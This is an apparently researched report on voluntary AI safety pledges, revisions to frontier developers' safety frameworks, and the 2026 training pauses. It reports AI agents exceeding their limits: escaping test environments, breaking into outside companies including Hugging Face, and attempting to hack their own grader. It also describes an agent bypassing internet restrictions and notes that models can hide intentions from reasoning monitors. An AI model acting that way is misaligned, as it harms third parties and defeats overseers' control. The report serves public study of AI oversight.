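On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six companies signed a one-page Accord on Super Intelligence. The name reflects an order he issued the same day, which told federal agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The law firm Crowell & Moring sets out the Accord's four layers of control in Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026):

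- Internal controls monitor models during training and deployment for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical threats. They should also stop models from hacking or gaining unintended access to other systems.
- An internal team makes sure that the controls and monitoring work, and fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor assesses the same controls and monitoring.
- An independent committee of the board of directors oversees the work and receives reports from the team and the auditor.

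On 3 December, officials met representatives of the six signatories (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) and set dates for some of these steps. CNA (2026) quotes the White House statement, which used firmer language for some dates than for others:

| Step | Date | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| Form an internal team and hire an external auditor | 31 December 2026 | "agreed" |
| Announce a process for putting internal controls in place | 31 December 2026 | "agreed" |
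| Have minimum internal standards for the controls | 31 January 2027 | "committed" |
| Hold a meeting of the independent board committee to review compliance | 31 January 2027 | "will aim" |

Three of the four dates are commitments, though none is legally binding. The date for the board meeting is only an aim, so a company that holds the meeting late will not have broken a promise.

The dates improve on the 2023 commitments because anyone will be able to ask in January whether a company has hired an auditor. It will be much harder to find out whether the auditor is any good. Companies choose and presumably pay their auditors, as they do for financial accounts, but the law regulates financial auditors and the rules they apply. Under the Accord, the signatories will meet regularly to set the standards themselves. The auditors will also start work up to a month before the minimum standards are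 due. Their reports go to the company's board, so the public will learn the results only if someone publishes them.

None of the four layers sets a level of danger at which a company must stop, so a company could satisfy the Accord by carefully monitoring and auditing a model it should not have trained.

### The Paris call of November 2026

President Macron hosted about 50 political leaders, company executives and researchers on 9 November 2026, some by video. The meeting ended with the Paris call for AI safety and security, which both governments and companies signed.

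Press reports disagree about who signed because the official lists differ. The lists agree on six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and nine companies (Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia). The Dutch list, in *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The Canadian list, in *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026), omits those three but includes a tenth company, Sakana AI, and four civil-society organisations.

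The three extra governments may have joined overnight, since the Dutch list appeared a day later and the call was open to new signatories. Alternatively, Dutch officials may have copied a list of attendees. The nine countries on the Dutch list are exactly France and the eight visiting countries named in ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026). Neither possibility explains why Sakana AI is missing. The safest count is therefore the six governments and nine companies that appear on both lists.

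According to Stanciuc (2026), *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, the United States did not sign the Paris Call, though its Treasury secretary took part. China, Google and Meta did not sign either. Of the six companies behind the White House Accord, only Anthropic and OpenAI appear on the Paris lists. Zhang and colleagues report that five more Chinese companies joined an updated version of their own industry's pledge in July 2025. The new text calls for stronger assessment of how people might abuse AI in "frontier fields".

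The firmest promise in the Paris call is that developers will build mechanisms that can stop a model, "including during training and internal use". This covers internal deployment, which many laws leave out. But the call sets no risk level at which a company must use these mechanisms. The promise also covers only operations within the developer's control, which excludes copies of a model that other people have downloaded.

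Other promises have more qualifications. Developers agree to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and in line with "existing practices and arrangements", so a company that allows little outside testing today could argue that it already complies. The signatories agree to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository for them. This could make companies much easier to compare, depending on how much they classify as sensitive. On serious incidents, the signatories only "recognize the value" of stronger reporting and of exploring whether a new mechanism for cooperation would help.

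The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the official Dutch version list "verification" among the areas that urgently need results. The official Canadian version omits the word, though Canada may have published an earlier draft. None of the versions names anyone to verify that the signatories keep their promises.

### Can pledges work without enforcement?

Stanciuc reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, thinks the Paris call lacks enforcement power. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he agreed with everything in the statement, but that it would never work without regulators to follow it up, because "it hasn't worked before."

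His conclusion is somewhat stronger than the evidence supports. Twelve of the 20 Seoul signatories apparently published a framework, and the companies in the White House study could document about half of what they had promised. This is a poor record for promises that companies wrote or accepted freely, but it isn't a complete failure. The evidence is weakest where enforcement would matter most, which is when a company would have to abandon a profitable model rather than just publish a document.

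Wang and colleagues acknowledge several advantages of voluntary measures. Companies can try different ways of meeting a commitment and focus on something other than reducing their legal risk. The same pledge can cover companies in countries with very different legal systems. This matters for the Paris call, because Canada, Bahrain and France would need years to negotiate a common statute, if they could agree on one at all.

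Pledges can also make later legislation easier. California passed SB 53 the year after the Seoul commitments. The commitments may not have caused the law, but legislators could require a kind of document that many companies already knew how to write. In the United States, a clear public promise may even have some legal force, because the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, though it would struggle to build a case on a promise to do something "where appropriate".

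The danger is that a government accepts voluntary steps and never makes them law. Trump described the Accord as "self-policing", and Crowell & Moring note that its text says only that turning the steps into law may make sense "over time". A bill before Congress, the FRONTIER Act, already contains many of the same principles, including independent evaluation. A legislator who opposes the bill can now argue that the companies are dealing with the problem. Wang and colleagues warn that a pledge can give the illusion of significant action when a company has changed nothing.

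They recommend that future pledges state exactly what counts as success, fit each signatory's business and let the public verify the results. For example, six months after signing, each company could publish a report on what it did for each commitment and what it changed as a result. On that schedule, reports on the Accord would be due at the end of March 2027 and reports on the Paris call in early May. Such reports would take little effort and would make it much clearer what a zero means, though a company could still exaggerate.

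Even a better-designed pledge would carry antitrust risk if companies used it to slow down together, because competition law exists partly to stop rivals from agreeing to hold back products. Crowell & Moring warn that the Accord's regular meetings on standards may raise antitrust concerns, and plaintiffs have already sued AI companies, alleging that they coordinated to "pace" development. Each company can safely promise to hire an auditor, but a joint promise to delay a dangerous model could lead to a lawsuit even if every company kept it. A statute that imposed the same delay on all of them would largely remove that risk.

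## How have developers changed their own safety rules?

A developer can revise its safety framework by changing the threshold, the evidence that triggers it, the required response or the exceptions. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind (Google's main AI laboratory) have all revised their frameworks more than once, and some of the changes made their rules stricter.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

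Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023. The policy set AI Safety Levels (ASLs), based on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. More capable models needed the safeguards of higher levels. If Anthropic's models became too capable for its safeguards, the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models", in the original wording quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

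The rules required Anthropic to test its models at every fourfold increase in effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) and every three months. The tests also needed a sixfold buffer, meaning they had to give a warning when a model had only a sixth of the effective compute at which it would become dangerous. If a model passed, its effective compute could then grow fourfold before the next test and still leave a margin of 6/4, or 1.5.

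Version 2.0, in October 2024, relaxed much of this. Anthropic explains in the change log of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* that the science of evaluation was too immature to support a precise buffer, and that tests fixed in advance could miss new dangers or exaggerate them. Staff instead had to make the case that a model was far enough from each threshold. Anthropic also added a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research and turned its threshold for self-replication into a "checkpoint". Reaching a checkpoint leads to more testing but doesn't automatically require stronger safeguards.

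Anthropic (2026) keeps a public page of these changes, where it admitted in 2024 that it had broken some of the original rules. It had finished one round of evaluations three days late, left out some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and run tests in one area that were not designed to establish the sixfold buffer. The new version extended the three-month interval to six months and removed the buffer. Loosening a rule after breaking it looks bad, but Anthropic disclosed the lapses itself and gave a believable reason for the longer interval, which is that rushing makes tests worse.

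A change Anthropic made in May 2025 is harder to defend. Version 2.2 of its policy no longer required ASL-3 security to protect model weights from sophisticated insiders. Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3. The company argued that the main danger at this level was large numbers of people getting past a model's filters, and that few employees could steal a model. This may be correct, but Anthropic lowered the standard just before it had to meet it.

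### The condition that replaced the promise

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026 and ended the company's general promise to hold back if it lacked adequate safeguards. The policy now separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which the company "cannot commit to following" alone. Anthropic's stated reason is a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others continued with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and influence policy.

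Fewer promises to delay remain. They apply to a "highly capable" model, which in practice means one that crosses the threshold for speeding up AI research.

| Situation | Must Anthropic delay? |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no rival will soon have such a model | Yes, until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or its lead disappears |
| Strong evidence that every rival with such a model has contained the risk | Yes, until its own safety is at least as good as theirs |
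| A rival is close, and its safety is weak or unknown | No |

When Anthropic leads, the duty lasts "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". The leading team in Armstrong and colleagues' model behaves similarly, keeping only as much safety as its lead allows.

The bottom row probably describes the normal state of the industry. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Amodei puts the leading American companies only a few months apart. The middle row applies only if every relevant rival is careful. If five rivals each had an independent 80% chance of having strong safeguards, the chance that all five did would be 0.8^5, or about 33%, and Anthropic would still need strong evidence that they did. Anthropic therefore has no duty to wait when it is unsure about its rivals, whereas under version 2.0 doubt about a model counted in favour of caution.

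Other parts of version 3.0 made the rules stricter. Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months on the dangers of its models and its reasons for continuing. If a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out important information, at least one outside reviewer must see a nearly complete version and publish a review. If the company justifies going ahead mainly by citing risks that rivals already pose, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust (a body meant to protect the company's public mission) must both approve. In April 2026 the trust gained the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers.

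The size of the change is disputed. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by an Anthropic employee who takes significant responsibility for the new version, points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had always warned that it might do so if rivals made no similar commitments. A critic replied in the discussion of the piece that Anthropic could have written the promise as conditional if it meant it that way, and that moving from an unconditional policy to a conditional one was a massive change.

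The 2023 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy allowed a substantial loosening only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling AI so recklessly that it threatened an imminent catastrophe, and only in consultation with governments. A footnote in the 2024 version added a much broader exception. It allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would have had to invoke that exception and acknowledge the danger, whereas Version 3.0 made it the default in 2026.

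### A threshold that kept moving

Anthropic has repeatedly redefined its threshold for AI research capability. It added the threshold in October 2024 and split it in two in March 2025. In version 3.0 of its safety policy, the main test became whether a model could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one year. In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that this meant doubling the rate at which AI capabilities improve, not the productivity of researchers.

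Estimates of how much Anthropic has sped up depend heavily on the measure. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's research. In informal polls and interviews, staff who used the company's best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. But the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models were growing only 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The staff's estimates were far above a doubling, while the benchmark estimate was just below one. The benchmark estimate also depends on the baseline, because METR compared recent progress with the period just before it, not with 2018–2024.

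A further revision in July 2026 narrowed the threshold to exclude cases where AI only makes up for a slowdown in other sources of progress. For example, if capabilities used to rise by 15 points a year but would now rise by only 7.5 without AI's help, AI could double that to 15 without crossing the threshold, because the overall trend would be unchanged. Anthropic conceded that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize". It argued that the threshold is meant to detect the start of dramatic self-improvement, which a steady trend gives less reason to expect. The argument is sensible, but the narrower definition also made it less likely that the company would have to declare the threshold crossed.

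On 5 November METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed the threshold. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ajeya Cotra of METR went further, writing that the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" appeared to have been crossed. Anthropic had removed some of the findings that most influenced METR's conclusions, so outsiders could not fully check them. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that publishing the causes of the speed-up would give rivals a plan for going faster.

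Five days after METR's review, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. The filing, which Zinner (2026) quotes in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, based this decision on expected future models and the overall rate of progress. A document published the day before had concluded, with some uncertainty, that the company's newest released model did not meet the threshold. Zinner points out that both can be true, since the document concerns a single model and the filing concerns the direction of the company's research.

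The decision supports one of the arguments for version 3.0. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by an AI governance research institute, notes that the old policy discouraged Anthropic from declaring a threshold crossed, because doing so could require very costly safeguards or a halt. Two weeks before the rewrite, the company had acknowledged that ruling out that a model had crossed its lower threshold for AI research increasingly depended on subjective judgment. When the answer is uncertain, a company that expects to stop if the threshold has been crossed has a strong reason to conclude that it hasn't.

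The decision also shows that the rewrite weakened Anthropic's commitments. The 2025 policy called for safeguards beyond ASL-3 at a similar threshold, and Anthropic had promised not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. In November 2026, the RSP required a delay only in the situations in the table above. Anthropic voluntarily postponed its next training run that month.

### From single models to the pace of research

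Policies against deploying dangerous models may also need to address the pace of research, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). Anthropic took up this gap in its own rules in its roadmap of 19 October 2026. The company aims to publish a framework on pace by 15 January 2027, or explain why it has not. Its target date for a proposal on government support for outside evaluators who work inside AI companies is 15 December 2026.

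These are goals that Anthropic can change, but it has met some of them early. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that in October, nearly three months ahead of schedule, the company completed an automated system for attacking its own biological-weapons filters. Anthropic did its own evaluation of the result, comparing the system's findings with those of outsiders it had offered rewards for finding weaknesses.

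Anthropic is trying out a 14-day wait on internal deployment that exempts safety research, according to The Geek's *Создатели Claude отложили обучение новой нейросети из-за опасений за безопасность*. METR found that Anthropic had completed three internal models between July and October, roughly six weeks apart. At that rate, 14 days is about a third of the time before the next model arrives. Research is slowed by less than that, since staff can keep using the previous model. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants in law would be longer than the six-week interval, so a company would always do its research with an older generation.

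### OpenAI's clause about rivals

OpenAI's safety rules originally had a stricter structure than they do now. Its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) rated models low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. OpenAI would release only models rated medium or lower with safeguards in place, and would stop developing any still rated critical with those safeguards.

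The second version, from April 2025, kept only the two upper thresholds. A model at "High" needs adequate safeguards before release, and one at "Critical" also needs them during development. OpenAI must halt development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that would be adequate. OpenAI now judges whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk instead of relying on scores, and it promised stronger requirements for meeting that standard in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025).

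The same version added the clause that lets OpenAI adjust its requirements after a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that the overall risk of severe harm won't rise meaningfully, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* also describes a new requirement to publish reports on how well the safeguards work.

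These conditions are tighter than Anthropic's, but the one on overall risk can fail when several companies use it. Suppose one developer's careless release creates a 2% yearly chance of a disaster. Five other developers then relax their safeguards, and each adds 0.2 percentage points. Each can claim that it barely changed the total, but together they raise it to 3%. Any rule that judges each company's contribution separately has this weakness.

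OpenAI also removed persuasion from the framework. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that the company no longer treated mass manipulation as a critical risk. OpenAI argued that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this unconvincing because the old Critical threshold had described a model able to persuade almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interest. In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate document for its legal obligations, the Frontier Governance Framework, which does cover harmful manipulation.

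AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called the 2025 version clearly better than the old one, partly because it addressed the danger of a misaligned model (one that pursues goals its developers did not intend) inside the company. But the review also found the new version "totally inadequate" on that danger, and complained that it did not specify how sure OpenAI had to be that a safeguard worked.

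### What did the August 2026 rewrite change?

On 18 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it would revise the Preparedness Framework, after its agents had attacked Hugging Face and its model Astra had shown signs of critical cyber ability. The announcement changed how OpenAI worked before it changed the framework's text. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) sets out requirements already in force:

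- Programs that run code written by a model need stronger isolation from the internet and from other systems.
- Automated monitors must watch all reinforcement learning (training by reward) and all evaluations that give tools to a model as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol or more so. For Astra, they must watch every use of tools.
- If a monitor reports a likely breach of a critical security boundary and staff cannot show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity.
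- OpenAI requires stronger evidence throughout training that a model behaves as intended.

These rules closed a gap. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reported that nobody had been monitoring the model that escaped. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power used to run the models it watches. With the same number of chips, it can run only about 83% (1/1.2) as much of that work as a rival that doesn't monitor.

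OpenAI also tightened its controls before confirming that Astra had critical abilities. It acted once it could not rule them out, and confirmed the rating more than three weeks later, according to *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

OpenAI has been slow to update the text of its framework. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, argues that developers should be required to write a structured safety argument before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, and describes the framework for this as still in preparation. According to *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), by 18 November OpenAI had introduced such arguments, required a safety review before a model moved to the next stage, and was training frontier models without live internet access. OpenAI could drop such practices more quietly than a written commitment.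 eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* therefore described the main test as whether the next framework would make the emergency measures permanent.

### Google DeepMind's framework

Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. It defined "critical capability levels" for autonomy, biology, cyberattacks and AI research. If a model approached one of these levels before the safeguards were ready, the company would pause development or deployment, or take other steps to keep the model from reaching that level without safeguards.

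In the second version, of February 2025, Google recommended a level of security for each capability and began to address models that deceive their developers. It also warned that its adoption of the framework might depend on whether other companies adopted similar protections, since some safeguards do society little good unless everyone uses them. OpenAI added a condition about rivals to its own framework two months later, along with a list of tests for using it, which Google had not included.

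In September 2025, the third version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework added a threshold for harmful manipulation, five months after OpenAI had dropped persuasion from its own framework. It also extended safety reviews to large-scale internal deployment of models with advanced AI research abilities. The two leading laboratories' opposite decisions on manipulation suggest that there was no settled view of how dangerous it was.

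### Do the companies' reasons hold up?

Developers have good reason to replace a fixed test with a broader judgment when measurement is immature. Anthropic had this difficulty with its own AI research threshold, and OpenAI has recently had it in searching for a shared measure. OpenAI proposes to base industry-wide limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is on average as unsure of the next word as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, concedes that laboratories' figures are hard to compare and do not reflect gains from step-by-step reasoning.

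A developer that can't tell how close a model is to a threshold should want a larger safety margin, so poor measurement does not justify a weaker response. Exceptions based on what rivals do have to be justified by the argument that it would be futile for one developer to stop alone.

That argument is strongest for misuse. If anyone can download a rival's model that helps with cyberattacks, blocking the same help in Claude or ChatGPT protects few people. The argument is much weaker for accidents inside a company. A rival's carelessness didn't make it safer for OpenAI to run unmonitored agents that could reach Hugging Face. Yet Anthropic's promises to delay the kind of model that would be most dangerous in internal use depend on what competitors do.

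Critics argue that a safety rule that can be relaxed under competition will fail when it is needed, because the pressure to cut safety is greatest when rivals are close. The texts mostly support this view. Anthropic's duty as leader ends if it loses its lead, and OpenAI's clause applies after a careless release, when the danger has already risen. Anthropic gave up its promise as a precaution, acknowledging in version 3.0 that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen". In Anthropic's defence, warning people in advance is more honest than breaking a promise under pressure, and an unconditional promise that nobody believes would not have restrained rivals.

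Conditional promises could support cooperation in the assurance game, where each developer prefers to hold back if the others do, but only if each company can see what its rivals are doing. According to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, OpenAI says it paused work in September without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards, and now wants common standards so that careful developers don't fall behind. Its proposal leaves open who would enforce those standards.

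SB 53 could make these promises firmer because it requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. But Anthropic, like OpenAI, keeps a separate document for legal requirements. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz recounts a complaint from Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, that Anthropic's legal document is weaker than the RSP and contains no binding rules on internal deployment. Amodei answered Calvin's wider criticisms by listing sacrifices the company had made, including supporting SB 53 and delaying its Mythos model. Those steps are evidence of good intentions, but a regulator can still enforce only the legal document, not the RSP.

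The main changes affected different parts of the rules:

| Date | Change | Part affected | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oct 2024 | Anthropic drops the sixfold buffer and fixed tests | Evidence | Mostly looser |
| Oct 2024 | Anthropic adds an AI research threshold | Threshold | Tighter |
| Feb 2025 | Google DeepMind makes adoption depend on rivals | Escape clause | Looser |
| Apr 2025 | OpenAI drops persuasion and adds its clause about rivals | Threshold, escape clause | Looser |
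| May 2025 | Anthropic excludes sophisticated insiders from ASL-3 security | Consequence | Looser |
| Sep 2025 | Google DeepMind adds manipulation and reviews of internal deployment | Threshold, consequence | Tighter |
| Feb 2026 | Anthropic makes its duty to delay depend on rivals | Consequence, escape clause | Looser |
| Feb 2026 | Anthropic requires regular Risk Reports and some outside review | Evidence | Tighter |
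| Jul 2026 | Anthropic narrows the AI research threshold | Threshold | Looser |
| Aug 2026 | OpenAI requires wider monitoring and stronger isolation | Consequence | Tighter |
| Nov 2026 | Anthropic tries a 14-day wait before using new models for capability research | Consequence | Tighter |

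## What happened when developers paused in 2026?

AI developers limited their own tests in 2026 because several models under evaluation had accessed real computer systems without permission. The most serious case came in July, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) left a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. Amodei (2026) notes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the targets were unrelated to the agents' task, and that the agents also tried to break into the program grading them. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal.

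KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists similar disclosures by other companies:

- On 30 July Anthropic said, after reviewing 141,000 evaluation runs, that its models had broken into three organisations.
- On 5 August Meta said that its Muse model had broken into another company because of a mistake in how an outside testing firm had set up an evaluation.
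- On 18 September Google said that Gemini had broken into three companies during a test in May.

Google's incident was the earliest of these but the last to become public, and only after the Wall Street Journal asked about it. The total number of incidents is uncertain. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that when California sued OpenAI in November, the state's attorney general alleged that the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 showing a "loss of control".

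Anthropic and OpenAI responded with a series of pauses, some of which overlapped.

| What the developer paused | Start | Length | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: external cyber evaluations, then some higher-risk training | 23 July for the evaluations | Several weeks for the training | Other training, model releases |
| OpenAI: work on Astra without stronger security | 7 August | Varied by project | Work that met the new controls |
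| OpenAI: reinforcement learning for models it meant to release | Before 18 August | Two weeks | Some other research |
| OpenAI: its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Before 18 August | Until 28 August | Smaller runs and evaluations |
| OpenAI: training and tool use for its most capable models | By 25 September | At least partly over by 18 November | Depends on how one reads the announcement |
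| OpenAI: public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Reported 28 September | No end date | Sale of earlier models |
| Anthropic: general release of new frontier models | Before 30 November | Until its misuse filters improve | Updates to existing models |
| Anthropic: pretraining of its next model | November | At least six weeks | Research and other training |

### The summer pauses

Anthropic stopped its external cyber evaluations two days after OpenAI announced that its models were behind the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic's 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, says the company also paused some higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks in which a model earns rewards. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that about 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy work,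 while product teams stopped developing new features. Each reassigned team had to meet security criteria before it could return to its previous work.

Tying the return to results is better than setting a date, because a team that falls behind can't just wait out the pause. But Anthropic wrote the criteria and decided whether its teams had met them. The break-ins that led to the pause happened during tests in which Anthropic had deliberately run the models without their normal cyber safeguards, so they are better evidence of weak barriers around the tests than of what Claude would do for an ordinary customer.

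On 7 August, OpenAI said that it "cannot rule out" that its unreleased Astra model could find and exploit unknown software flaws without human help. At first, it paused only those internal activities with Astra that did not yet meet its new security requirements (Fiegerman, 2026, *OpenAI pauses work on new Astra model to boost safeguards*). Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote that the company needed "a little" longer to release the model safely.

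The wider pause became public on 18 August. OpenAI had stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its research environments, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). It had also stopped running frontier models on its research computers wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access, then reviewed those projects one at a time. OpenAI prioritized safety and alignment work when moving projects to the more secure systems. It kept its largest planned training run on hold while it used smaller runs to gather evidence about how the models behaved.

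At that point OpenAI gave no timetable for resuming the suspended Astra work. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says the company restarted the largest run ten days later. It began releasing Astra to selected customers on 3 September, 27 days after first saying it could not rule out critical cyber abilities.

A few weeks may be enough to isolate a network properly, but they are much less likely to be enough to establish that a model's goals match its developers' goals. OpenAI relies partly on monitoring a model's reasoning for signs of trouble, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after cyberattack* notes that OpenAI's own research in 2025 found that a model that knows about the monitoring can learn to hide its intentions.

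Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the non-profit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune (2026) that the summer slowdowns were a good first step. He wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc decisions, and thought serious preventative controls still seemed to be missing. His concern about verification was justified, because in August outsiders had to rely on both companies' own statements about when work had stopped and restarted.

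### Has OpenAI's September pause ended?

OpenAI paused again within a month. On 20 September an agent in a training run got past its internet restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India. OpenAI stopped that run and by 25 September had announced a pause on "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models. (Inference means running a trained model.) The Associated Press instead linked the decision to the discovery that OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites over the summer. Both may have contributed.

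The announcement has two possible readings. If "with tool-use" describes only inference, OpenAI stopped all other training of these models. If it describes training and evaluation too, OpenAI could have kept training them on tasks that needed no tools. Press reports mostly took the first, stricter reading and treated the announcement as a general pause in training the latest models.

At least part of the pause is over. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published on 18 November, describes the company training frontier models without live internet access. OpenAI had promised to resume training only once it was confident in additional safeguards, and the ban on live access looks like one of them. It's less clear when training restarted, or how much of the evaluation and tool use has resumed.

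In late September OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release publicly in October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. Shelving it was a more demanding restraint than a two-week training pause, because OpenAI had a nearly finished product and a specific reason not to sell it. The decision suggests that internal tests can still stop a release at a company under commercial pressure. But shelving a public release does not by itself prevent a developer from using the model in its own research.

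### Anthropic's delay

On 30 November Amodei described several separate measures in one essay, and some news reports conflated them. Anthropic delayed the pretraining of a model that doesn't exist yet by six weeks, from November to January. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026), for example, presents this as a delay to a model's release.

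Anthropic paused general release for a different reason. It had found that its misuse classifiers, which detect harmful requests, were not good enough for more capable models. It also restricted its staff's use of one frontier model while it did further testing and strengthened its monitoring. It continued to update its Mythos and Fable models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. How much the release pause restrains Anthropic therefore depends on how Anthropic distinguishes an update from a new frontier model.

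Amodei said no incident prompted the pretraining delay. Anthropic is using the time to make its model weights harder to steal and to improve alignment, and will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by January. Dozens of technical staff had already moved to safety and security projects, and more than 100 others, including senior technical leaders, are following. Mathur reports that Anthropic has repaired over 18,000 security flaws in its own systems and is replacing some outside software with in-house versions. Anthropic also waits 14 days before using a new model for capability research, but this wait doesn't apply to safety work.

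Amodei called a six-week delay substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A delay that long uses up about half of a three-month lead. Chinese models are usually six to twelve months behind, so the same delay uses up roughly 12–23% of that gap.

The delay looks smaller beside the rough doubling in Anthropic's pace that METR had estimated. Even if Anthropic lost six full weeks of progress over a year, the other 46 weeks at double speed would produce as much progress as 92 weeks at the old speed. The actual loss is probably less than six weeks, since research continues while pretraining is on hold.

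### What did pausing cost?

Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened on 30 November, according to Nolan, and closed 15.9% higher at $106.45, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Investors seemed to disagree with the simple model of a race, in which a developer that holds back alone gets the worst result.

One day's trading is weak evidence that investors reward restraint, though. Anthropic had been a public company for only 11 days, during which its value had fallen from $2 trillion to around $1.3 trillion, and shares that volatile could have jumped for many reasons. Rumours that Anthropic had used AI to make a breakthrough in defeating encryption had spread over the weekend, though the company had not confirmed them. Some investors also already knew about a delay from the prospectus. And Amodei's essay called for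 laws that would slow Anthropic's rivals too, which shareholders may have liked more than the delay itself.

Even if the delay caused the rise, investors may have taken the delay as a sign that Anthropic was confident in its lead. A struggling company that announced the same delay might see its shares fall.

Google released Gemini 4 Neon in mid-November, about two weeks before Anthropic announced its delay, and must have been developing it for much longer, so the release can't have been a response to the announcement. The release also doesn't show that any customers switched, so it doesn't establish that a careful company loses customers to its rival while it waits. Anthropic's pause on general releases is more likely to have caused an immediate loss, because customers who wanted the newest model might have turned to Google.

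The pretraining delay will probably not affect sales until 2027, when the delayed model would have been ready. Even then, Anthropic's sales could grow quickly and still be lower than they would have been without the delay.

Developers have already borne other costs, though these are hard to estimate. According to Help Net Security, OpenAI's new security standards caused "significant costs and delays to frontier research", and Amodei called Anthropic's delays to releases and internal use costly. Engineers who repair test environments also have less time to build products. Only part of the total cost should be attributed to restraint, because some of this work would have been necessary anyway. A company whose models attack other businesses also risks lawsuits and lost customers.

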